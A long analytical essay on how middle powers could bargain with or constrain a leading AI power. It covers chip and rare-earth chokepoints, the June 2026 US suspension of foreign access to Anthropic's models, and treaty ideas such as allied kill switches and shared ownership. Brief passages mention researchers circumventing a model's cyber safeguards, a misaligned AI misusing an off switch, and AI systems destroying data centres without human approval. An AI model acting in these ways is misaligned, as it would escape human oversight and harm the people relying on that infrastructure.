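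China kept the means to withhold these minerals again. Its exporters still need licences and are barred from selling the minerals to the American military. On 9 November 2026 the two governments extended the truce, but only until 10 January 2027. The United States suspended measures against China's shipping industry and extended 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had urged China to keep the promises it made in Busan. A former senior official told The National that some people in the government thought China had delivered too little, particularly of critical minerals. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its 2024 ban until 27 January. The next day Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

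Nearly two years of Chinese pressure had delayed one American export rule and won China some relief on trade. By then, the United States was urging other countries to help it find suppliers outside China. There is no sign that the pressure slowed American companies' development of AI.

China's other customers mostly looked after themselves. In November 2025 the European Union was working out its own licensing arrangement with Beijing, according to The Independent's *European Union welcomes suspension of China's rare earth controls*. In July 2026 China cut off Sindlhauser Materials, a small German supplier to ASML that relies almost entirely on Chinese minerals, apparently in retaliation for European sanctions over Russia. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* (2026) reports that officials think Beijing spent a year and a half gathering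 information on Western supply chains and used it to pick out Sindlhauser. If so, China used something like the panopticon effect to find a chokepoint.

On 26 November the EU took Yusha Group, a Chinese textile company, off its sanctions list. 聯合新聞網's *歐盟中國制裁企業「一換一」 艾司摩爾供應商有望解除管制* (2026) describes this as half of a swap for Sindlhauser, a German coatings company that supplies ASML. Beijing had not yet announced that it would lift its controls on Sindlhauser. The Netherlands may have the strongest chokepoint in Europe, but China could put pressure on the Dutch through this German supplier.

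### Why the Netherlands has less leverage than China

Dylan studied how much leverage the Dutch had by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about negotiations from 2022 to 2024. Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its better deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch would not have acted so soon without this pressure, but they seem to have gained some time. They agreed to limits in January 2023, introduced them in June and let ASML keep shipping under licence for months afterwards. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

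However, both governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024 after American complaints. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. The Biden administration was patient mainly because it valued its alliances, and many of the officials wished they had pushed harder.

The United States has little to fear from the Netherlands withholding ASML's machines, because ASML depends so heavily on American technology. It makes EUV machines under an American licence, with a light source from California and chips designed with American software. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can restrict foreign goods made with American technology, and one former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". If the Dutch withheld machines, the Americans could respond by withholding parts,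 then use finance or military protection as leverage. Both countries would suffer, but the Netherlands would probably have to give in first.

This is only one case, and the Dutch were resisting an American request rather than threatening an embargo. An administration that cared less about its allies might push them harder, which would give them more reason to retaliate but no better means of doing so.

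Dylan concludes that a supplier has leverage only if the leader cannot easily replace what it sells, if a cut-off would hurt the leader more than the supplier, and if the supplier can withstand retaliation long enough. Leicht likewise argues that a middle power's contribution must be valuable enough that a great power cannot simply exploit the middle power's dependence. China met these conditions in 2025, at least for a few months. Rare earths are a tiny part of its exports and, unlike the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, it does not rely on American soldiers for its defence. Taiwan probably has the strongest chokepoint but is the least able to use it, because it counts on American help against a Chinese invasion.

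Suppliers are also private companies that need American orders. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid €3.85 billion for 23% of ASML and promised another €1.38 billion for research, because they needed EUV to succeed. South Korean memory makers have committed much of their output in long-term contracts, which an embargo would force them to break. The present shortage makes refusing an order less costly, since a company with a waiting list can sell to the next customer. But American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so many of the customers on the waiting list are probably American too.

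### How long the leverage lasts

An embargo on chips works slowly. If the leader's computing power would otherwise double every year, a complete six-month halt in deliveries would leave it with about 70% of what it would have had. ASML could do damage sooner by withdrawing the engineers who maintain its machines in customers' factories. But many of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, which the Netherlands would need as partners.

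A threat to withhold supplies also gives the leader a reason to find substitutes. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that restricting China too severely could create a competitor, according to Xataka's *ASML advierte*. The United States would be a more dangerous competitor, because it has more money and already makes some of the parts that are hardest to produce.

Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argued the same month that finding leverage at chokepoints is "valuable in almost every technological future". They think it is most valuable in what they call "Chokepoint World", where AI progresses fast, the best systems are far better than cheap ones, and a supplier most needs a way to keep its access.

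This is good advice about what to own, because an indispensable product earns money even if the government never threatens to withhold it. Dylan expects ASML's revenues to grow as demand for computing power rises. But in Chokepoint World the leverage might also disappear fastest. If American AI systems could do the work of thousands of engineers, they might find a replacement for ASML's machines in much less than a decade, so a supplier would have to strike its bargain before then.

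The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends keeping such leverage within allied coalitions and using it as a deterrent rather than a routine weapon. The leverage should then last longer, since the leader has less reason to replace a supplier it trusts.

### The threat to turn to China

Forethought proposes a stronger threat, in which allies would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the United States denied them the frontier AI they needed for their security. Allies with no alternative to the United States can only ask for favours, so Forethought wants them to build a relationship with China that makes the threat believable. It admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

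The threat would get Washington's attention, because a shortage of advanced chips is one of the main constraints on China, but it would be hard to carry out. The United States could use the foreign direct product rule to forbid the sales and could stop supplying parts for the machines. It could also withdraw its military protection just as the ally was strengthening China, the country it most needed protection from, so Taiwan could hardly make the threat at all.

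China has also shown that it will withhold supplies over political disputes. In January 2026 it began restricting rare-earth exports to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about a possible war over Taiwan, according to 自由財經's *反制中國稀土武器 日本有王牌？* (2026). Commentators suggested that Japan could withhold photoresist in return, but the Japanese government denied reports of any such restriction. An ally that left the United States for China might be replacing one unreliable supplier with another.

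Even an unsuccessful threat could make the United States race harder. If the Dutch or Japanese government seemed ready to equip China, American officials would have good reason to treat that government as a security risk and deny it access to their best models. If an ally carried out the threat, the American lead would shrink, leaving the United States less room for caution.

A milder alternative is to use Chinese open-weight models where they are good enough. This would not require giving China any chips or machines, but the threat to leave would put much less pressure on Washington.

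### Keeping a coalition of suppliers together

Brookings argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others have considerable strength if they act together. Staying together would be difficult once the leader began to offer them separate deals.

Suppose five suppliers are considering an embargo. Each supplier that joins loses 2 through missed sales and retaliation, and gains 5 if at least four join, so a successful embargo is worth 3 to each participant. If the leader offers 4 to any supplier that keeps selling, every supplier will prefer to keep selling, even one that is certain the others will join.

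The coalition could fine defectors 1.5 or do them an equivalent amount of harm. Defecting would then be worth 2.5.

| A supplier's choice | If at least three of the other four hold | If fewer than three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | −2 |
| Defect, without a penalty | 4 | 4 |
| Defect, with a penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the penalty, a supplier that is sure its partners will hold does better by holding too. But a supplier that holds when too few of the others do loses 2 and gains nothing. Holding is better on average only if the supplier thinks there is more than a 90% chance that at least three of the other four will hold. If those four decide independently, each has to be about 86% likely to hold. This is a stag hunt that requires a lot of trust. A penalty of 3.5 would lower the required chance from 90% to 50%.

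The leader needs to win over only two suppliers, which would cost it 8. It could limit its offer to the first two that accept, so that each supplier would worry about being too late. The penalty for defecting would also have to be much larger if defectors could share in what the coalition won. For example, if the embargo persuaded Washington to give every ally access to its AI, a supplier that defected while the other four kept to the embargo would get 4 from the leader and 5 from the embargo. Only a penalty above 6 would then deter it. A coalition that wanted to stop superintelligence would have this problem too, because its success would protect defectors as much as everyone else.

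A coalition can also include too many countries. The Bennett School (2026) recommends small groups in which each country excels at a different part of a product, so that none dominates. Its example is a group of companies, one of them American, that make optical parts for AI chips. A group like that may discourage its members from bullying one another, but it could hardly organise an embargo against the United States.

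Some suppliers matter more than others. If Taiwan defected, TSMC could go on making American chips with the machines it already has, and the embargo would probably fail even if the other four suppliers kept to it. But TSMC needs ASML's engineers and Japanese photoresist to keep its factories running, so the Netherlands and Japan could punish Taiwan by withholding both. Washington's best response would be to move more of the chip industry to the United States. TSMC's factories in Arizona would still need Dutch engineers and Japanese chemicals, but Taiwan would have less to withhold.

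## Bargaining for access to the leader's systems

Most middle powers have more to offer the United States than to threaten it with. They have customers, money, skills and sites for data centres, and they mostly want access to American AI in return. A country sure of its access has less reason to build a rival system, but in June 2026 the United States showed that it could withdraw access quickly.

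### Grades of access

Access can mean anything from a chatbot subscription to a say in how a company trains its next model.

| Grade | What the follower gets | How the leader could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The models that any customer can buy, on the same terms as Americans | At once, by ordering companies to stop serving foreigners |
| Early or restricted models | Systems that the developer considers too dangerous for general sale, usually for chosen institutions | At once, by shortening the list of institutions |
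| Military use | Models for the follower's armed forces and intelligence services | At once if the models run in the United States; more slowly if copies run on the follower's own computers |
| Guaranteed computing capacity | A reserved supply of chips, preferably on the follower's territory | Slowly, since chips already delivered keep running |
| A say in how systems are built | Influence over safety tests, release dates or the rules a model follows | At any time, by ignoring the advice |

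Forethought thinks that public use might be enough to keep a middle power prosperous. A company that wants to make money with AI also needs factories, experienced workers, suppliers and a brand that customers trust, and most of these are outside the United States. If several developers sell similar models and undercut one another, most of the profit should go to the firms that use AI. Public use would no longer be enough if one developer pulled far enough ahead to set its own prices, or if robots became a cheap substitute for foreign factories and workers.

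Restricted models matter more for security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems. By June, members of this programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many other developers to have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months. A country outside the programme may therefore have a year or less before attackers can use such models to search the software in its hospitals and power stations for flaws it had no chance to find first.

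### What access changes

Access to the leader's systems makes second place worth more, which in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues reduces what a country gains by speeding up. A follower whose banks and hospitals run on American models would also harm itself if it sabotaged American data centres. Its engineers would know roughly what those models can do, so its government would be less likely to mistake an ordinary product for a bid for dominance.

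These benefits shrink if the leader keeps much stronger systems for itself. A foreign ministry that subscribes to a commercial chatbot learns nothing from it about an unreleased model at the Pentagon. A government that fears military domination will also want AI for its own forces, which the United States is unlikely to give China on any terms. Bargaining for access therefore mostly removes the motive to race from countries that had little ability to race.

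The leader has reasons to refuse access. A model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers, and any foreign customer might pass on what it learns or use the model's answers to train a competitor. Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect American security agencies to push for tighter limits as models gain stronger cyber and military abilities, which would make access harder to get as it becomes more valuable. They think allies might lobby for a tiered system that keeps some access for their government agencies while the public loses access to the most powerful models.

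### The suspension of June 2026

At the start of June, America's allies had reason to be optimistic about gaining access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. The next day Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of countries that includes Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, India, Japan and South Korea.

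On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing members. On Friday the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

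Anthropic's other models stayed available. These should have included Mythos Preview, which foreign institutions had been promised ten days earlier. However, Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* describes the 150 organisations as Mythos 5 users who lost access to that model.

The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. American export rules have long covered software and technical data as well as goods, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that these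 rules suit the transfer of a definite item, such as a file. A customer who sends a question to a model in an American data centre gets back only an answer, so it is hard to say what the company has exported. Hoefer adds that repeated orders like this could become a general policy before anyone has debated one.

Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. If those tests were fair, the order denied America's allies an ability to find these flaws that they could have got from China. However, Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, and the government has not published its letter. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos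 and might copy it.

European politicians mostly concluded that they needed their own AI. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects their reactions. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been trying out the model. Geert Wilders, leader of the Dutch far right, wanted access to Fable 5 restored and called for faster work on Dutch models.

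G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Several delegations talked to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about a "trusted partners" scheme that would exempt chosen countries or companies from the ban. The French president argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, stressed that both sides gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, because European and American financial systems are connected. The summit ended without an agreement on access. Clubic reports that Washington also turned down a request for a bilateral exemption.

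On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On the same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, but only to a small group of partners, 20 according to The Stack, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limited release as a short-term step that the government had requested and that should not become the default. Winter-Levy and his colleagues instead describe it as Washington barring a public release.

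Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. The government later lifted its restrictions on OpenAI too.

America's allies regained access, but there is little sign that they won it by bargaining. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to its new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. On 30 June, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when foreign members of Glasswing could use Mythos 5. Pressure from allies may have sped up the decision to lift the restrictions, but Anthropic's American customers had also lost access to the models, and that probably influenced the decision more.

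The ban hurt Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Once AI companies can check nationality reliably, Washington will be able to cut off an ally's access with much less harm to its own citizens.

### What a follower can offer

Forethought suggests that middle powers build secure data centres together with American AI companies in return for guaranteed access. The leader gains land, electricity and perhaps faster construction. The leader could still stop the companies from running their best models there, but the host would keep the chips and could run other models on them. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large. Washington did not authorise advanced chips for G42, the Emirati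 company building the campus, until November. The order of June 2026 made no exception for countries that host data centres.

Forethought expects AI companies to like such deals because data centres abroad would strengthen them against their own government. The US government might object for that reason.

Governments could also offer the developers capital in return for a stake. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. But a shareholder cannot vote down an export control, and Qataris and Singaporeans lost access to Fable 5 along with everybody else. A stake is more useful as insurance. If American AI companies take over much of the world economy, a country that owns part of them will at least share in the profits, unless Washington freezes its assets.

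Becoming a large customer is the easiest option, because businesses will buy useful AI anyway. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, agreed to provide Anthropic's models to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries. At the G7 summit, von der Leyen described Europe as a leading market for industrial AI, according to The National (2026). But the AI company gets most of the benefit from these sales, while its government decides whether to cut off foreigners. Leicht also notes that technology companies used to accept Europe's rules because of the size of its market, and that this leverage has recently begun to fail. A short suspension loses the leader few sales. Macron's warning matters more over several years, if customers who no longer trust American suppliers start to build their businesses around other models.

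A middle power might instead contribute skills or data that the leader lacks. Leicht suggests industrial data from Israel and Singapore, robotics from South Korea and Japan, and the factories of Germany and Japan. In his view, AI multiplies what a country can already produce. If it tripled a factory's output, an ally with 40 factories would add the output of 120 to America's side in a contest with China, so Washington would have good reason to let that ally use its best models. Factories remain useful to the leader as long as they keep producing. Data is much worse to bargain with, because the leader can keep using it once it has been handed over. A country with valuable data would do better to sell access to new data each year than to hand over everything at once.

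Britain already contributes testing skills. Its AI Security Institute spent weeks helping to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users still received no exemption three days later.

Supporting the leader's foreign policy gives an ally the most bargaining power when the leader needs votes, bases or help in restricting exports to China. But the leader can easily take that support for granted, since an ally that has already sent troops or joined an embargo cannot undo that. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. The United States suspended the deal in December because it wanted trade concessions. The deal was not legally binding, so Britain had little to appeal to beyond goodwill.

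A deal to trade chips for access would be harder for the leader to break, at least while it needs new chips every year, because the supplier could stop deliveries as soon as the leader stopped sharing. Only a few countries could offer such a deal, and none has publicly signed one. Taiwan made the most relevant agreement in January 2026, when its companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, much of it in chip production. In return, Washington lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, but it did not guarantee Taiwan access to AI. Even a deal that did exchange chips for access would need some other guarantee once the leader no longer depended on its allies.

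Leicht advises governments to negotiate as early as they can, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. His advice applies to all of these instruments, but an early agreement is only useful if it can hold even when the US government later changes its mind.

Nearly everything followers can offer would also help the leader go faster. American companies need data centres, investment, sales and chips to train their next models. Forethought openly accepts this, since its plan relies on the United States needing help to beat China. So a successful bargain would probably make the leader share more without slowing it down. A follower that wants both could ask for something besides access, such as a right for its own experts to test new models before release. Anthropic's promises to Washington in June show that a developer under pressure will agree to quite extensive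 testing.

### Access or models of one's own

*Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations before the 2026 suspension, warns that a special relationship with an AI superpower would leave a middle power open to coercion. It argues that having its own models would be safer, particularly for sensitive government work. The suspension made this argument much stronger. Washington was not trying to extract anything from Europe at the time, and an administration that wanted concessions could threaten another suspension.

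Britain has an uncomfortable precedent in nuclear weapons. British scientists helped to develop the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries. Britain then built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 helped to change American minds, but Britain had become a partner worth having largely because it had developed these weapons on its own.

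Applying this to AI would be expensive. Britain's first bomb still worked ten years later, but a frontier model can fall behind within months, so a country would have to keep paying to catch up. The European Council on Foreign Relations concedes that a single country probably couldn't afford this. By its figures, the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, and all other countries together released 13. The council therefore proposes a club in which middle powers share research, chips and costs, and look for cheaper methods that the Americans and Chinese have neglected. The EU plans to spend €20 billion on "gigafactories", computing centres with up to 100,000 advanced chips. In June, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

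European researchers disagree about whether Europe should invest in its own AI or bargain for access. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Gitta Kutyniok, of LMU Munich, who wants an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks Europe will be unable to compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investments and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, says that Mistral has "fallen far behind" in the past two years and that Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation it would need. Mistral was reportedly seeking €3 billion in June, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. American companies have spent far more than that.

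Röttger's approach looks more realistic for the next few years, partly because even a home-built model would depend on chips that Washington can restrict.

A home-built model also has to be better than the open-weight models that anyone can download, or there is little point in paying for it. Suppose that the best American models are worth 10 a year to a country and a free open-weight model is worth 7. The country then loses 3 a year if Washington cuts it off, so it should not make concessions worth more than that to keep access. A model of its own might be worth 8 and cost 5 a year to develop, so the country would be spending 5 a year to reduce its possible loss by only 1.

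If open-weight models fell far behind and were worth only 1, the country would lose 9 in a cut-off, and Washington could demand much larger concessions. A home-built model worth 8 would reduce that loss by 7, so it could be worth 5 a year to a government that thought a long cut-off was very likely. Whether access or a home-built model is the better choice therefore depends a great deal on how close open-weight models stay to the frontier.

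So far they have stayed within about four months on average, but this may not last. Leicht warns that followers can catch up more easily in the early years of a new technique, and that governments may stop developers from publishing models with military uses. Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, also thinks nobody should count on companies to keep giving their models away.

Open-weight models that reason at length before answering also need especially large amounts of computing power. Leicht proposes that middle powers buy enough chips to run essential services at home and stay out of the frontier race. This is a sensible minimum, since the same chips could run American models while access lasts and open ones during a suspension. But a government would have to test the switch in advance. A hospital that had built its systems around Fable 5 could not have moved them to a Chinese model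 over the weekend of 13 June, even if it had enough chips.

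## Making the leader's promises binding

A country can bargain with the leader only while the leader needs something from it. Forethought worries that superintelligence could end that need. If the United States produced 99% of the world's output, it would have little use for Dutch machines or Japanese chemicals. Nuclear weapons might still give Russia and China some leverage, as Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, but most middle powers have no nuclear weapons. To get around the commitment problem, followers need promises that would hold even when they could no longer punish a breach.

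### What a promise has to survive

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because officials leave office or power changes the ones who stay. In September 1944, for example, Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed that full atomic cooperation would continue after the war. Roosevelt died the following April, and most of the members of Congress who ended the cooperation in 1946 did not know about the agreement.

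Patell and Guest argue that the leader can't show good faith by making a large sacrifice, as governments often do, because a leader that secretly planned to dominate everyone would make the same sacrifice. It would gain even more than an honest leader from delaying an attack until it was too strong to lose. A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gains from domination.

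Promises can prevent an attack even if the follower only partly believes them. Suppose a follower would lose 10 if the leader dominated it and 3 in a preventive war. It sees a 70% chance that AI can give any state the power to dominate others, a 70% chance that the leader will get that power and an 80% chance that the leader would use it. The expected loss from waiting is 3.9, which is more than the loss from war, so the follower attacks. If several half-convincing promises lowered the 80% to 50%, the expected loss would fall to about 2.5 and the follower would wait. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining measures that would each be too weak alone. They add that the promises might have to last only until the follower catches up.

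### Data centres that others could disable

The leader could put something valuable where another country can take it if the leader breaks its promises. Patell and Guest compare this to escrow, in which a third party holds assets until both sides have done what they agreed to do. Money is a poor choice, since the leader could wait until it got the money back and then attack. AI chips are a better choice. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States tried to subjugate anyone.

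AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a deal between the United States and China, goes much further. Its "Plan A" would put nearly all American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada.

Companies already have some reason to build abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. It ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive locations, but another year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. However, the Emirates host American troops, so they would be a doubtful place to hold American property hostage.

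Followers would have to know how much of the leader's computing power was abroad and be sure that it had no large data centre hidden at home. They would also want American forces kept well away from the host country. Even then, the leader could copy its models out before anyone destroyed the chips, or send troops to seize the site. Patell and Guest point out that if the host could destroy the chips at once, the leader would have to attack the host at the same time as its intended victim.

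The host may not have long to decide. Plan A pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 but lets companies keep adding chips. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes runaway AI research five times faster, research that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed a week to confirm a violation might be too late.

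Forethought doubts even more that anyone would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but fear of losing its own in return would deter it. China would also come out of the exchange relatively weaker. Under Plan A, in 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's working AI chips and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the older chips in storage and China has 8%. If only the stored chips survived, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one.

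Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations, when they would bargain for technology, money and security guarantees. A host could threaten to seize the chips over an unrelated dispute. A third country could also bomb the chips and leave each superpower suspecting the other.

### Kill switches held by allies

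Allies could instead have the ability to disable data centres wherever they are located. To secure a chips-for-access deal, Forethought proposes that allies be able to destroy American data centres if Washington cut off an ally's access to frontier AI, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. A less drastic version, also part of Plan A, uses chips that stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from abroad.

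The allies would have to check that the off switch was on every important chip and still worked. The leader could secretly disable it, or build a second stock of chips without it. The leader could also make the switch too harmful to use. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that once power grids, communications and finance depend on an AI system, shutting it down could do enormous damage. The allies would be harmed too if their own banks and hospitals used the same data centres.

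The states must also decide how many allies have to agree to a shutdown. Suppose eight allies each hold a switch, and each has a 1% chance per year of using it wrongly, through error, hacking or a coup. If any one of them can shut everything down, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is nearly 8% per year. Requiring three of the eight to act together would cut this to less than one in 10,000, if these failures were independent. But the leader could then escape punishment by bribing or frightening six allies instead of all eight.

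Barnett and Scher, who want an "off switch" for dangerous AI development, ask how to stop people from using the switch in an illegitimate power grab. They also worry that hackers or a misaligned AI system could use it to shut down everyone else's AI. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for detailing how each side could destroy the other's computing power but including almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions together.

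States could make the punishment automatic so that it doesn't depend on people being willing to carry it out. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without human approval. Patell and Guest consider a similar mechanism that would cut power to military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. They cite as a precedent the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Once a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

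Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic switch for data centres would be stronger because it would not depend on anyone's recognition. It would also be more dangerous, because an enemy that could fake evidence of an American attack could trigger it and destroy American computing power.

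### Shared ownership of the project

There might be less need to punish the leader if other countries owned part of the project from the start. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs jointly with companies, starting with a pilot project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a similar project, though its author calls it work in progress.

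The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that refrained from building rival systems, and outside investors could buy the remaining 23%. Half the computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches.

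Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what rules it should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But companies could buy equity without votes. If they bought all of the 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the first requirement by itself. The allies' real protection is therefore the second requirement, that six of the nine founders agree. The draft treaty omits it, probably by oversight.

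Forethought would also encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could unlock it unless six of them consented. The allies would need to verify that the Americans had kept no complete copy. But a model must be unlocked to run, so a government that seized the data centres on its soil might still get a working copy.

This arrangement would make the leader share, but would not slow it down at first. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, reasoning that a project with no close competitor could pause when its work became dangerous. If China declined to join, it would face a richer and more united rival, and might race harder.

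### What happened to Intelsat

Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how members invested money, paid for what they used, and received a return on their capital and access to the technology. Comsat, a private company that the US government had set up, managed the system.

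Votes depended on expected use. The Americans started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed them at least 50.5%. Important decisions also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes. If a dispute over matters such as budgets or launches lasted 60 days, that requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

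The interim agreements promised a renegotiation, and the resulting *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979, and created a procedure for separate regional systems, although the United States had wanted to keep a single network. It kept the original idea that members invest in the system and share in its ownership.

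Governments jointly owned Intelsat until 2001, and the United States did a lot to end that arrangement. In 1984 President Reagan decided that American satellite systems that competed with Intelsat were in the national interest, and in 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States no longer needed Intelsat to win friends in developing countries. In June 2025 the private company's shareholders voted to sell it to SES, a rival from Luxembourg, and wind it up (Intelsat, 2025).

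American voting power in Intelsat fell as promised, which is encouraging for allies. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could postpone difficult questions until their position improved. An AI lead might grow, and MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence later. Forethought's draft treaty nevertheless postpones the final terms until as late as five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever is sooner. Allies could have almost no bargaining power by then. They should probably insist on settling the final terms first, even if negotiations take longer than the two years Intelsat needed.

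### Benefits, laws and inspectors

A follower that mostly fears poverty might settle for a guaranteed share of the profits. Under Forethought's treaty, half of the 10% reserved for well-behaved countries would go in equal amounts to each country and half according to population. If the project made $1 trillion a year and 180 countries qualified, a country with 1% of their total population would get about $780 million. For a country of 80 million people, that is less than $10 per person. The payments would matter only if profits grew far beyond those of any company today.

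Recipients of a profit share would need to see the project's accounts, since the leader could reinvest all the profits in the next training run and pay out nothing. If the leader is the United States, a new majority in Congress could also cancel the payments, because in American courts a later act overrides an earlier treaty. Profit sharing would give every recipient a financial interest in the leader's success, and perhaps a reason to keep quiet about reckless development.

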